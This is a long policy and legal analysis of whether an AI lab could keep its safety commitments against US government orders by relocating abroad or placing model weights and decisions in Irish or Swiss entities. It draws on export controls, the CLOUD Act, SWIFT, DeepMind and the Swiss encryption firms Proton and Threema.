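Buying compute from a foreign supplier doesn't necessarily help a lab move abroad. In August Anthropic agreed to spend $45 billion over six years with Nscale, a London company, but Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic signs $45B compute deal with Britain's Nscale*, notes that the capacity is in West Virginia. Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, describes Anthropic's plan for its own data centres as a way to rely less on Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which are its competitors as well as its suppliers and investors. The plan isn't aimed at independence from Washington. Outside partners would provide the land and power and manage the sites.

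A lab that cared more about its safety commitments than its market position could move to Zurich with a few hundred people, accept that it would fall behind, and keep every commitment. Redwood's argument doesn't rule this out. But the commitments would then apply to models that mattered less each year, while the labs that stayed built the dangerous ones.

**Officials would want to stop a move.** Redwood thinks the government would block one even to a close ally. It cites the White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025, which treats AI dominance as a national security imperative, and a since-rescinded Biden-era rule that would have made companies keep at least half their compute in the United States. The June letter tested Redwood's view. The British government asked for an exemption and was told there was "zero chance", according to Stan (2026), in *Trump rejects UK plea for Anthropic AI ban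 exemption*.

Some of the evidence from 2026 fits Redwood's argument less well. While the June letter was in force, Hegseth boasted that his department had kicked Anthropic out of its building for good, and the department said it had moved at least two-thirds of its AI workflows to other models, as Fortune (2026) reported. Officials who were that pleased to lose Anthropic as a supplier might not mind if it left the country. Commerce also withdrew its letter after 18 days, and the administration has been fairly permissive about selling AI chips abroad. Redwood replies that American companies profit from chip sales and the government can stop them later, whereas the government would gain little from a lab's departure and might never get the lab back.

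Officials probably would not all agree to block a lab's move abroad, but a president can use export controls and emergency powers without their agreement.

### A slow move, or a new lab

A lab might hope to avoid a confrontation by leaving gradually, hiring more staff in London each year and leasing more of its new data centres abroad. Redwood expects a backlash against this too, but a lab has plenty of room to take the early steps. Constantin (2026), in *US AI giants are flocking to London*, reports that Anthropic and OpenAI are among the American companies taking record amounts of office space there. Renting offices is ordinary business expansion and does not require an export licence.

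A lab could probably move a minority of its operations abroad gradually, but it's hard to see how it could move the rest. The government can watch the foreign share grow and act when it becomes worrying. By then the lab will have revealed its intentions, and most of its chips will still be in America.

The argument against moving applies less to founding a new lab abroad, since a new lab has nothing to smuggle out and no American data centre to abandon. Former researchers from Google DeepMind and Meta founded Mistral in Paris in 2023. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, also chose Paris for his new company, AMI Labs, which raised about $1 billion in early 2026. Redwood accepts that the government probably can't stop individuals from leaving with their own money, but doubts that their knowledge would be enough to keep up with the labs they left.

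The amount of money needed is one reason to doubt that a frontier lab could move abroad. *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, an analysis by Josh You for the research group Epoch AI, puts Anthropic's spending on computing and related infrastructure at almost $10 billion between July and September 2026. The US government could also restrict the lab's supply of chips, since it can press manufacturers anywhere in the world to cut off a customer by threatening the manufacturers' access to American equipment and software. A new foreign lab could therefore still face a chip embargo, even though it would be out of reach of a Pentagon supply order. Starting a new lab also wouldn't protect the promises that an existing lab has made about models it already has.

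### The European offers

People began discussing a move to Europe for Anthropic within days of the Pentagon dispute. In March 2026, the AI policy writer Anton Leicht argued against the idea in *Can You Poach A Frontier Lab?*. He wrote that a frontier lab was closer to a thin wrapper around a very large amount of compute, and that his European friends were wrongly treating it as a group of clever engineers who might be persuaded to move from San Francisco to Paris.

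By his figures, Anthropic alone had about a million of Amazon's Trainium2 chips coming online at a 2.2-gigawatt campus, plus capacity from Google and a separate $50 billion data centre deal. All of EuroHPC, the EU's public supercomputing programme, had roughly 57,000 AI accelerators. A planned one-gigawatt supercomputer in France had got no further than a memorandum of understanding, and the EU's proposed "gigafactories" would not operate before 2028.

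The comparison is a little unfair to Europe because it leaves out private data centres, though many of those belong to American cloud companies. But the gap has widened since. In the newsletter post *AI*, which draws on reporting by The Information, Parekh (2026) puts Anthropic's data centre capacity at 1.4 gigawatts in 2025 and 5 in 2026, with 9.5 planned for 2027 and more than 15 for 2028. If each of EuroHPC's 57,000 accelerators needs 1.5 kilowatts, including cooling, together they would draw about 86 megawatts, less than 2 percent of Anthropic's 2026 figure.

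The other main obstacle Leicht identified was capital. Anthropic wanted to be the first big AI developer on the stock market, and moving would have meant persuading investors again, probably on a smaller exchange. That worry has passed. Anthropic listed on Nasdaq in November and raised a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Foreign companies can list on Nasdaq too, so the listing doesn't tie Anthropic to Delaware, but no company has ever raised close to that much on a European exchange.

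Leicht also thought a public invitation would do harm even if everyone knew Anthropic would decline it. The administration could call the company disloyal, and the company would have to reject the idea loudly to protect itself, which would make quieter cooperation harder.

On June 28, while the export letter was still in force, the Austrian government released a letter from Alexander Pröll, its state secretary for digitalisation, to Henna Virkkunen, the European Commission's executive vice-president for technological sovereignty. Pröll proposed that Europeans explore "the strategic establishment and participation of Anthropic within the European Union" (quoted in Stanciuc, 2026, *Austria asks the EU to consider giving Anthropic a home in Europe*). He offered legal certainty, market access, capital and compatible values. He did not explain how it could be done, and he conceded that people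 would doubt it was possible.

Anthropic did not immediately reply to a request for comment, according to a Reuters report in The Express Tribune, *Austria urges Europe to host Anthropic following US curbs on AI access* (2026). Two weeks earlier, Virkkunen had said that the American order underlined "the need for Europe's technological sovereignty", according to Xinhua's *EU official says Europe not security risk after U.S. AI access cut* (2026). She meant reducing Europe's dependence on foreign technology, which importing an American lab would do only indirectly at best. Commerce withdrew its letter two days after Pröll's became public, which removed the immediate reason for the offer. Anthropic's November prospectus still lists Delaware as its place of incorporation and San Francisco as its head office.

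### Spreading a minority of the business

Leicht himself proposes that allied democracies attract a sizeable minority of American labs' compute, business and government work. They could offer long government contracts, money from pension and sovereign wealth funds, faster permits for power plants and data centres, and copyright rules that let labs train models as freely as they can in America. He suggests that Canada and Europe start, preferably joined by Britain, and that they present the plan to Washington as investment in American firms.

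The work a lab could most obviously spread across countries is serving customers, because a data centre in Sweden can answer questions from Swedish users without taking part in research. But less than a third of the $8.9 billion that Anthropic spent on compute in the first half of 2026 went to serving customers, and most went to research and development, which produces the next model, according to *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026). Leicht warns that little would change if labs opened large foreign offices but kept their critical work in the United States.

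This plan has mixed benefits for a lab's safety commitments. Contracts with allied governments would have made losing the Pentagon's less damaging to Anthropic, but they would have made the June letter more damaging, because an order that cuts off foreigners hurts a lab more if it has many foreign customers.

Leicht also acknowledges that his plan gives the host countries leverage. He says a government with 10 percent of the world's computing capacity for running AI models could take it offline and drive up prices everywhere, much as oil producers with small market shares have done. A host could also enforce its contract by refusing to let the local data centre serve anyone else. That power might protect a lab from an American demand to break its promises, but the host could also use it to make demands of its own.

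### RISC-V International and Manus

Two organisations in related industries did move, with very different results. The first was the foundation that maintained RISC-V, a free, published standard for the basic instructions a computer chip understands. The foundation was a Delaware non-profit whose members included American and Chinese companies. In 2019, as the US government tightened restrictions on Huawei, the foundation's chief executive, Calista Redmond, told Reuters that members around the world would be more comfortable if it were not incorporated in the United States. It became a Swiss association, RISC-V International, in 2020.

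Some Republican lawmakers objected to the RISC-V Foundation's move to Switzerland, but the government had almost nothing it could restrict. The foundation's main asset was a document that anyone could download, and US export rules generally do not cover published information. However, the move protected only the association. Its Swiss domicile could not have prevented the US from restricting what American companies and citizens could contribute to RISC-V, as members of Congress from both parties urged the Biden administration to do in 2023.

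An AI lab could make itself equally hard to control by publishing its weights. But it could then no longer limit what anyone did with them, so publishing would not help a lab that is moving abroad in order to keep its limits in place.

Manus is a closer comparison to a frontier lab. Its Chinese founders built an AI agent that carries out tasks on a computer using other companies' models, including Anthropic's Claude, so the company had no frontier models or giant data centres to move. In 2025 it moved its headquarters to Singapore, transferred key engineers there and laid off much of its staff in China. In December Meta agreed to buy it, reportedly for more than $2 billion.

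In January 2026 China's Ministry of Commerce announced it would examine whether the sale complied with Chinese rules on technology exports and foreign investment. In March the Financial Times reported that officials had called two of the founders, Xiao Hong and Ji Yichao, to a meeting in Beijing and then barred them from leaving the country. In April China's main economic planning agency prohibited the acquisition and ordered the parties to undo it.

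Manus, the seller, was a Singaporean company by then. It was still connected to China only by its founders' nationality and the place where they had developed the technology, neither of which it could change. The American government could not copy Beijing's methods exactly, because US courts would review a travel ban on a company's founders much more closely. But it can revoke passports on national security grounds, a power the Supreme Court upheld in *Haig v. Agee* (1981).

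Beijing apparently tolerated the move to Singapore for months and intervened when an American company was about to own the company. This timing gives some support to the idea that a government will tolerate a company's move abroad until it sees a rival benefit from it.

### Does threatening to leave work?

Redwood concludes that AI companies can't use relocation as a bargaining chip, though it notes that they have tried. The best-documented examples are from OpenAI, and none involved leaving the United States.

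In May 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that the company might stop operating in the European Union if it could not comply with the planned AI Act. European politicians reacted angrily, and two days later he said that OpenAI had no plans to leave. The final law treated general-purpose models more lightly than some drafts, but OpenAI and many others had been seeking that through ordinary lobbying, so it's hard to give the threat much credit. The threat was still believable, because a lab that leaves a foreign market can keep its computers even though it loses customers.

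In August 2024 OpenAI opposed SB 1047, a California AI safety bill, warning in a letter that it could drive engineers and entrepreneurs out of the state. State Senator Scott Wiener, the bill's author, replied that it would apply to any company doing business in California, wherever it had its headquarters. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, objecting mainly that it regulated models by their size instead of by how risky their uses were. A year later he signed another AI safety bill, SB 53.

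The most successful threat to leave may be one that OpenAI denies making. In September 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI executives had discussed leaving California if state officials blocked the company's restructuring. OpenAI said it had no such plans. The following month California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, decided not to oppose the restructuring. He listed OpenAI's commitment to stay in the state among the concessions he had won, so he must have thought it could leave. Altman, however, said publicly that he had told Bonta the company would not threaten to leave.

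A lab can credibly hint that it will leave California because the state can't stop it from moving to Texas. But the federal government can stop a company from moving to France, or at least make the attempt ruinous, so the same hint would be much less effective there. It might even prompt the government to freeze the lab's assets before they could be moved. The most a lab can credibly threaten is to build its next data centre abroad, using money it has not yet promised to someone in America.

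## Can a foreign subsidiary keep models or decisions out of reach?

A lab that can't move abroad could keep its American parent company, form a subsidiary in Dublin, and give that subsidiary the model weights or a veto over how the group uses them. If the US government then gave the parent an order about the models, the parent would reply that it had no power to comply.

This reply is weak because the parent owns the subsidiary. Irish company law lets a sole shareholder remove directors by a simple vote, normally on 28 days' notice, and a company's constitution can let the parent act faster. Irish directors who refuse an instruction from San Francisco could lose their seats within about a month. Their position is stronger if the instruction would break Irish or EU law, because their replacements would have to refuse it too. American courts usually give more weight to what the parent can get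 the subsidiary to do than to which company nominally owns the server.

### Microsoft's emails in Dublin

The best-known dispute began in December 2013, when a magistrate judge in New York issued a warrant for a Microsoft customer's emails in a drug investigation. Microsoft handed over the account details it kept in the United States but refused to hand over the emails, which were in a Dublin data centre run by an Irish subsidiary. The warrant relied on the Stored Communications Act of 1986, and Microsoft argued that Congress had not extended that law abroad.

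Microsoft did not argue that its Irish company could refuse to cooperate. Staff at its American headquarters could retrieve the emails with a database program, without help from anyone in Ireland. The trial court thought this was enough to require Microsoft to hand them over. In July 2016 the federal appeals court in New York disagreed, holding that the Act was meant to protect privacy and that the invasion of privacy would happen where Microsoft stored the emails.

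Microsoft had won because of where its server was, but its victory lasted less than two years. Congress passed the CLOUD Act in March 2018, while the government's appeal was before the Supreme Court. The act requires providers to hand over data in their "possession, custody, or control" in response to such a warrant, wherever the data is stored. The Supreme Court declared the case moot on April 17, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cross-Border Data Sharing Under the CLOUD Act*. By then the government had obtained a new warrant for the same emails.

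The CLOUD Act applies only to customers' communications and related records, which probably include a user's stored chats with an AI model. Model weights are a lab's own property, so a CLOUD Act warrant would not reach them. But a prosecutor or a party to a lawsuit could demand them with an ordinary subpoena, and courts apply much the same test of whether the company controls the material.

### What counts as control

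Some American courts define control as a legal right to the information, and others as the practical ability to get it (Global Data Review, 2019). The practical test makes it harder for corporate groups to withhold a subsidiary's data. According to *Whose Law Governs Canadian Data?*, courts routinely order a parent to produce a foreign subsidiary's data if the parent has legal authority, technical access or operational leverage over it.

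The uncertainty affects investigators too. *Defining the Scope of Possession Custody or Control* (Hemmings, Srinivasan and Swire, 2020) expects cautious investigators to use slow treaty requests to foreign governments and bolder ones to demand more than the law allows. A lab in a dispute like Anthropic's would be unwise to count on investigators being cautious.

A parent can sometimes show that it has no control. The National Law Review describes a case in which the parent had little to do with the subsidiary's daily business, received no financial statements from it, shared no employees or office with it, and rarely saw its documents. It's hard to imagine an AI lab keeping that much distance from the company that held its best model. *Memorandum* (2024), by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, concludes that European companies cannot have a US parent if they want to avoid the CLOUD Act completely.

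Separation works better between companies that don't own each other. In 1999 the Ninth Circuit, which covers California, refused to order the American accounting firm Coopers & Lybrand to produce subpoenaed documents that its Swiss namesake held. The two firms belonged to the same international network, but neither owned the other, and the American firm had no legal right to demand the documents.

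A lab could copy this arrangement by handing its weights to an independent company in Zurich, but it could not then stop that company from selling the model for uses the lab had ruled out. It could write restrictions into a licence, but a licence that let the lab take the weights back would also give an American court something to enforce. To keep its safety commitments, a lab needs largely the same control that makes it possible to order the lab to break them.

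Microsoft tried a version of this with customer data from 2016, when it began offering a German cloud service in which T-Systems, a subsidiary of Deutsche Telekom, acted as trustee and controlled access to customers' files. Microsoft could not open the files without permission from the trustee or the customer. This gave Microsoft a serious argument under the control test, but the service lagged behind its main cloud, and the company stopped taking new customers in 2018 and closed the service in 2021. In June 2025 Microsoft France's legal director told a French senator under oath that he could not guarantee that American authorities would never obtain French citizens' data without French approval.

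### Objecting when foreign law conflicts

The CLOUD Act lets a provider ask a court to cancel or narrow a demand that conflicts with foreign law, but only under strict conditions. The provider has 14 days to object. It must reasonably believe that the customer is not an American and does not live in the United States, and that complying would create a material risk of breaking the law of a "qualifying" foreign government. The court then weighs the interests of both governments, the likely penalties abroad, the provider's ties to the United States, the importance of the data and whether investigators could get it another way.

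A government qualifies only if it has a data-sharing agreement with the United States under the Act. Britain and Australia have agreements in force. The EU opened talks in 2019 but had not reached an agreement by 2025, so Irish law would not have supported this kind of objection.

A provider can still make the older argument that courts should avoid forcing anyone to break another country's law. Article 48 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives this argument some support, because it restricts transfers that rest only on a foreign court's order. American judges weigh such conflicts case by case and have often ordered disclosure anyway. In the early 1980s, a Florida grand jury sought records from the Caribbean branches of the Bank of Nova Scotia. The Canadian bank cited local secrecy laws, and the court fined it about $1.8 million for the delay.

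A successful objection protects a foreign customer's files, but it does not help a lab that has received an order to change a model or sell it to the army.

### What the Irish companies do

American technology firms set up in Ireland to have a local company that signs contracts with European users and can give them a single main regulator for personal data, not to escape American orders. Under the GDPR, a company with its main EU establishment in Ireland deals chiefly with Ireland's Data Protection Commission on cross-border matters. OpenAI had no such establishment in early 2023, so Italy's regulator could act alone in ordering it to stop processing Italians' data.

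In February 2024 the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, advised that a company's EU head office counts as its main establishment only if that office decides why and how the company processes personal data and can have those decisions carried out. If the company makes those decisions in California, it shouldn't get a lead regulator. A lab with an Irish head office therefore has a reason to give that office some real authority, though only over personal data. Under the EU's AI Act, the European Commission supervises general-purpose models, so an Irish address does not let a lab choose its regulator for them.

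Tax is the other attraction. Ireland taxes trading profits at 12.5 percent, with a minimum of 15 percent for large groups since 2024, and many American firms have put valuable intellectual property in Irish subsidiaries. Those subsidiaries can still pay their profits to their American parents, as the Irish Times shows for a single year in *Microsoft’s Irish subsidiaries paid close to $50bn in dividends to parent* (2026).

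Anthropic's Irish company mainly deals with customers. When the office opened, a spokesman said Anthropic hoped Ireland would be its "lead establishment" in the EU, according to the Business Post's *Anthropic follows rival OpenAI with Irish operation*. Under Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* for the European Economic Area and Switzerland, users contract with Anthropic Ireland, Limited and not with its affiliates. British consumers also contract with the Irish company, under a change Anthropic announced in *Updates to our Acceptable Use Policy*. Anthropic Ireland is also the provider of Claude.ai in the EU under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, according to an Anthropic transparency report.

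RTÉ's *AI company Anthropic announces 200 jobs in Ireland* puts the eventual headcount of the growing Irish office at close to 300, in engineering, sales, finance, legal work and operations. Its staff also have a stake in the group's success, since Anthropic made €8.4 million of share awards through the Dublin operation, according to The Irish Times' *Anthropic’s Irish staff poised to benefit from IPO following €8.4m share awards* (2026). An Irish manager who defied headquarters in San Francisco would risk losing their job and possibly a good deal of stock.

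OpenAI's Irish company became the direct provider to EU users on February 15, 2024, according to The Currency's *What we know from OpenAI's first year doing business in Ireland*. OpenAI Ireland's *Abridged Financial Statements* for that year describe a small company with one issued share, worth €1, and an average of 17 staff. The parent covers the subsidiary's costs plus a margin. The subsidiary acts only as an agent on customer contracts, so it does not count the full price as its own revenue.

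At the end of 2024, other OpenAI companies owed the Irish company €127.2 million. It owed the group €100.9 million and owed another €27.0 million in value-added tax, a total of €127.9 million. European customers' money seems to have passed through the Irish company on paper, with very little staying there. Its accumulated profit was €441,962.

These accounts make it unlikely that OpenAI Ireland held or ran frontier models in 2024. They list no intangible assets, and the company had spent €34,199 on equipment, well below the price of one high-end AI server. It owed outside suppliers less than €8,000, so it wasn't running up large bills for rented computing either. The accounts don't rule out a copy of the weights on a European server that another OpenAI company paid for. The business has also grown since then, and the Irish Times' *OpenAI to create 200 jobs in Dublin* (2026) gives a planned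 total of 450 roles.

No public evidence shows that either Irish company controls model weights or has a right to refuse its parent. According to OpenAI Ireland's accounts, the group controls all of the company's voting rights. A subsidiary can be the contracting party for European users without controlling what the product does.

### A subsidiary is a foreigner under export law

Giving an Irish company real control would mean sending it the weights, and US export rules treat that company as a foreign person. The Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that the definition covers companies not incorporated in the United States as well as individual foreigners. The definition makes no exception for a subsidiary wholly owned by an American parent.

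Export controls could stop a lab from moving its models to a foreign subsidiary. The June 2026 letter to Anthropic covered transfers to any foreign person in the world, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), so Anthropic would have needed permission to send the weights to Anthropic Ireland. A second letter, on June 26, exempted Anthropic's foreign employees for Mythos 5 but did not address the other model, Fable 5.

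Outside such episodes a lab may well be free to send its weights to Dublin, since the government dropped its January 2025 rule on exporting them. That rule would have let companies in 18 friendly countries receive controlled weights under a licence exception, provided their ultimate parents were also based in those countries or the United States. Ireland was on the list, so an American lab could have used the exception for its Irish subsidiary. A lab with a Swiss parent could not have used it, because Switzerland was not on the list.

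The timing of a transfer matters more than ownership. If a lab copies a model to Dublin before the Commerce Department sends a letter restricting its export, the copy is lawful, but sending it afterwards may be a crime. Once the copy is in Dublin, officials can no longer stop the transfer that mattered most, though US export rules still apply if someone sends the US-origin technology on to a third country.

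### SWIFT and the subpoenas to Virginia

The strongest example of a foreign company moving data out of the US government's reach is SWIFT, the Belgian cooperative that carries payment messages between banks. Its member banks own it, so no American parent could give it orders. But its data centre in Virginia held copies of messages from around the world.

After the attacks of September 11, 2001, the US Treasury served subpoenas on that centre under emergency economic powers and searched the data for terrorist financing. SWIFT complied and negotiated limits on the searches. The programme stayed secret until the *New York Times* revealed it in June 2006. The privacy commission in Belgium, where SWIFT was domiciled, then found that the company had broken Belgian law.

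SWIFT responded by building a new data centre in Switzerland and, from the end of 2009, it stopped copying messages sent within Europe to Virginia. The subpoenas no longer reached those messages, so the US government had to negotiate with the EU for access. In February 2010 the European Parliament rejected a first, interim agreement by 378 votes to 196. A revised agreement took effect that August.

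Under the revised agreement, the Treasury sends its requests to Europol, the EU's police agency, which checks them before SWIFT hands over any data. The Treasury may search the data only for terrorism, and overseers can question or block searches. These safeguards are an improvement over a secret subpoena. But SWIFT still hands over European data in bulk, and critics have long complained that Europol approves requests too readily.

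The restructuring also did not protect SWIFT from other kinds of pressure, and a payment network that lost access to American banks would have had little value. In early 2012, while the US Congress was considering sanctions on SWIFT itself, the EU ordered SWIFT to cut off sanctioned Iranian banks, and it did. In 2018 the US restored sanctions that European governments opposed. The EU had made it illegal for European companies to comply with them, yet SWIFT suspended a number of Iranian banks that November, citing the stability of the financial system.

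A lab that copied SWIFT would gain roughly the same protection. If its weights were in Europe and its American staff had no access to them, US officials would need to ask a European authority for help or threaten the lab's American business. But SWIFT also had the backing of a parliament that was angry about privacy, and a lab's usage policy might not win the 378 votes that privacy did.

### DeepMind's attempt to become independent

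DeepMind came closest among leading labs to testing whether a foreign subsidiary can protect its own principles. Google bought the London company in 2014. DeepMind's founders said the terms of the sale barred military or intelligence use of its technology and included an ethics board to oversee it. Google never disclosed who sat on that board.

From about 2015, DeepMind's founders sought a separate legal structure and discussed forms similar to a non-profit's, because they thought a single corporation should not control very powerful AI. The *Wall Street Journal* reported in May 2021 that Google had ended the talks. Google was paying for DeepMind's researchers and computing, and had little reason to give up control of what it had bought. In 2023 it merged DeepMind with its Google Brain team.

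The limits on military use did not last either. Google promised in 2018, after employees protested against a Pentagon drone-imagery project, that it would not build AI for weapons or for surveillance that violated international norms. By 2024 about 200 DeepMind employees had signed a letter asking Google to end its military contracts. In February 2025 Google dropped the promise. Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's co-founder and chief executive, co-wrote the post announcing the new principles, in which he argued that democracies should lead in AI development. In December 2025 the Pentagon launched GenAI.mil with Google's Gemini as its first model. The Information reported in April 2026 that Google had agreed to let the Pentagon use its models on classified systems for any lawful government purpose.

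DeepMind gave up its limits without any government forcing it to. It was a British company with a British headquarters and a well-known founder, but it depended on its parent, Google, for money, chips and customers. Its domicile would have mattered only if its directors had been able to refuse Google. A subsidiary's promise holds only as long as its parent is willing to keep it, and a parent under pressure from the US government is likely to be less willing than Google was in 2014.

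### Five orders to one lab

Suppose a lab has a Swiss parent company, an Irish subsidiary that contracts with European users, and an American subsidiary that employs most of the staff and runs the data centres. The model weights are in the United States. The US government gives the lab five orders.

| Order | Who can carry it out | Can the Swiss or Irish company stop it? |
|---|---|---|
| Hand over a European user's chats | The American company, if its staff can open the files | Only if the group has already locked those staff out |
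| Stop foreign access to the model | The American company, which runs the servers | No. The Irish company keeps its contracts but has no service to deliver |
| Supply the military | The American company | No. The parent could tell its American managers to refuse, but they would face the penalties |
| Remove a safeguard | Engineers in California | Not reliably. The American company could argue in court that nobody may compel this work, but it could argue that without a foreign parent |
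| Keep silent | The American company and any staff who know of the order | No. They may never hear about it |

A prosecutor could also pursue the Swiss parent directly. In 1982 a New York grand jury investigating tax evasion demanded documents from Marc Rich & Co., a Swiss commodities trader with an American subsidiary. The company argued that it was Swiss and American courts had no authority over it, but the courts ruled that they did because the suspected scheme had operated partly in the United States. A judge fined the company $50,000 a day until it complied. The Swiss government then seized documents to stop them from leaving the country, which kept some of them in Switzerland for a time, but the fines continued and reached about $21 million.

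Suppose the lab moves its weights and nearly all of its staff to Ireland before it receives any order, and finds enough computing power there. Such a move is unlikely because it would be enormously expensive. The lab keeps American customers and a small American sales company whose employees cannot access the weights or the European files.

The order for records takes longer to carry out. The sales company has nothing to hand over, so investigators must serve the Irish company directly or ask the Irish authorities for help under a treaty. Ireland will probably help in an ordinary criminal case, but an Irish official will look at the request before the user's chats reach Washington.

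Stopping foreign access becomes much harder, because no one in America can switch off the model. The Commerce Department could claim that the weights are still American technology and forbid the Irish company to share them further. That claim would weaken as the lab trained new models in Ireland. Officials would then have to threaten the lab's chip supply or put the lab on a trade blacklist, as they have done with Chinese firms.

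An order to supply the military would reach only the sales company, which could be forced to sell whatever access it had. If the Irish company cut off that access, the Pentagon could exclude the lab from its contracts, but that would matter little to a lab that did not want to supply it. Ireland and the EU would also have authority over exports with military uses.

The move would help most with the order to remove a safeguard. Retraining a model takes skilled people with access to the weights, and those people would be in Dublin. An American judge could fine the sales company but could not jail an Irish engineer who stayed in Ireland. However, this protects only models that the lab has kept to itself. If the Pentagon already had a copy of the weights, its contractors could try to train the safeguard out.

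An American gag order would bind the sales company, but an Irish executive who learned of the demand independently could talk about it. In practice, the sales staff might be the only people who knew. Ireland also has its own secrecy rules for interception and police work, so a lab that escaped an American gag order could receive an Irish one.

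## What has Swiss domicile done for encryption firms?

Companies that sell private email and messaging have long advertised a Swiss address as protection from foreign governments. Several of them have their managers and engineers in Switzerland, so they are a fairer test of foreign domicile than a lab that moved only on paper would be.

### What Swiss law offers

Article 271 of the Swiss Criminal Code makes it a crime to do a public authority's work, such as gathering evidence, for a foreign state on Swiss soil without permission. The lawyer Martin Steiger (2026) explains in *Schweizer Tech-Unternehmen dürfen Kundendaten direkt an EU-Strafverfolgungsbehörden herausgeben* that a Swiss company may therefore be committing an offence if it sends customer data straight to a foreign prosecutor. An exception covers some requests under the Council of Europe's cybercrime convention.

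Foreign prosecutors who want data from a Swiss company normally have to ask the Swiss authorities for help. Swiss officials check the request against Swiss law. They generally compel a company to hand over data only if the suspected conduct would also be a crime in Switzerland, and they can refuse if the offence is mainly political. If they approve the request, they issue a Swiss order, which the company must obey.

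This arrangement covers evidence in criminal cases, which is only a small part of what a government might want from an AI lab. The US government could not use it to demand that a Swiss lab retrain a model or supply an army. But Article 271 probably wouldn't forbid the lab from doing those things either, since training a model is ordinary commercial work, not a task reserved for officials. The lab could refuse such a US demand, but it could not claim that Swiss criminal law required it to refuse.

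The rule on evidence has also become weaker. Since August 18, 2026, prosecutors in EU countries have been able to demand data directly from companies that offer services in the EU, wherever the data is stored. Companies that ignore these demands risk penalties of up to 2 percent of worldwide turnover, according to Orrick's *New EU Rules on Cross-Border Access to Electronic Evidence* (2026). Swiss providers with European customers had to choose between breaking EU law and breaking Swiss law, and they asked their government for help. On October 28, it responded by allowing providers to apply for permits to answer EU prosecutors directly. Each permit lasts up to two years, and the provider can apply again.

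The permits remove only the risk under Article 271. In an interview for ICTjournal's *Preuves électroniques* (2026), the lawyer Alexandre Jotterand says that Swiss rules on telecommunications and professional secrecy still apply, so providers will have to check each order against them within very short deadlines. He adds that the EU rules cover services that store data for their users if they have a substantial link to the EU, such as many users there. A Swiss AI lab that kept its European users' chats would probably be covered.

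American prosecutors still have to go through the Swiss authorities. But Switzerland made its exception to Article 271 about ten weeks after the EU rules took effect. The companies that the article was supposed to protect had asked for the exception because they needed the European market more than the protection.

### Proton and Swiss orders

Proton, an encrypted email provider founded in Geneva in 2014, is the best-known company to rely on this system. In 2021 French police wanted to identify people in a group that had occupied buildings near the Place Sainte-Marthe in Paris. They sent a request to the Swiss authorities through Europol, according to a TechCrunch report summarised by Euronews (2021). Under an order from the Swiss authorities, Proton gave them the IP address (the number that identifies an internet connection) of a climate activist, whom French police then arrested.

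Proton got the address by logging the account's connections, which it began doing only after the order arrived, CyberScoop reported. The company had said it kept no such logs by default, and many users had taken that to mean it never would.

Proton replied that it had received a binding Swiss order that it could not appeal, and that three authorities in two countries had approved the request. It also said that it could not have handed over the contents of any email because it could not decrypt them. Both points seem fair. But the approvals did not stop police from pursuing people who had occupied buildings with a procedure that Proton said was typically reserved for serious crimes.

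404 Media's *Proton Mail Helped FBI Unmask Anonymous ‘Stop Cop City’ Protester* describes a court record from a more recent case, about an email account affiliated with protests against a police training centre in Atlanta. Investigators were looking into arson, vandalism and doxing. Proton gave payment data to the Swiss government, which passed it to the FBI, and the FBI used it to identify the person allegedly behind the account. Switzerland doesn't let companies answer the FBI directly, so the data had to go through a Swiss official, which delayed the disclosure but didn't prevent it.

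Requests like these are a small share of the orders Proton receives. Its email service received 26 orders in 2017 and more than 11,000 in 2024. The figures in the table come from Proton's *Transparency report*, which also covers the company's virtual private network (VPN), a service that hides a user's IP address from the websites they visit.

| Year | Orders to Proton Mail | Proton Mail complied | Orders to Proton VPN | Proton VPN complied |
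|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 6,243 | 4,920 | 121 | 0 |
| 2022 | 6,995 | 5,957 | 80 | 0 |
| 2023 | 6,378 | 5,971 | 60 | 0 |
| 2024 | 11,023 | 10,368 | 53 | 0 |
| 2025 | 9,301 | 8,313 | 59 | 0 |

Proton's email service and its VPN are both subject to Swiss courts. In 2025 Proton complied with about 89 percent of the orders for its email service and none of those for its VPN. It refused the VPN orders because it keeps no record of who connected to which server, and Swiss law does not currently require it to keep one. Proton rejected another 47 VPN orders in the first half of 2026, all approved through the Swiss legal system, according to CyberInsider's *Proton says it rejected all 47 data requests targeting VPN users*.

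The comparison is imperfect because an email provider needs some information to run an account, and the police ask the two services for different things. But the VPN's users are safer than the email provider's because the VPN company has nothing to hand over, and Swiss domicile can't explain that difference.

### What Threema won in court

A Swiss company's legal classification determines whether it may avoid collecting data. Under the *Federal Act on the Surveillance of Post and Telecommunications*, a telecommunications provider must supply the content of a suspect's communications on request, along with metadata such as who contacted whom and when. It must generally also store metadata for six months. Companies that only offer a service over the internet have much lighter duties. They have to tolerate surveillance and hand over what they have, but they don't have to store data about everyone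 in case the police want it later.

In 2018 the Swiss surveillance service classified Threema, a messaging app, as a telecommunications provider. Threema challenged this in court and won in 2020, then again before the Federal Supreme Court in April 2021. The judges based their decision on who was responsible to the customer for carrying the signal. Threema's users get their internet connections from someone else, and Threema only puts messages onto those connections. It therefore counted as an internet service, which has lighter surveillance duties than a telecommunications provider. Proton won a similar ruling for email in October 2021.

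These were valuable victories, and independent courts willing to overrule a surveillance agency are a good reason to choose a country. But the judges were interpreting a definition, which a government can change. They did not find a right to run a service that holds little information about its users.

### The Swiss government's attempt to widen surveillance

In January 2025 the Swiss government proposed revising a surveillance ordinance, which it can do without a vote in parliament. Providers would have had to identify users and store certain data once they had 5,000 users, and the heaviest duties would have started at one million. According to Bodoky, a journalist at the Swiss retailer Galaxus, the draft would also have made providers remove some encryption, though not end-to-end encryption, in which only the sender and the recipient hold the keys. *Digital companies balk at Swiss plans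 to tighten surveillance rules* (Tar, 2025) reports that larger VPNs would have had to keep metadata for six months. The industry called this a ban on VPNs without logs. The requirement would have ended the no-logs practice that had let Proton VPN turn down every order.

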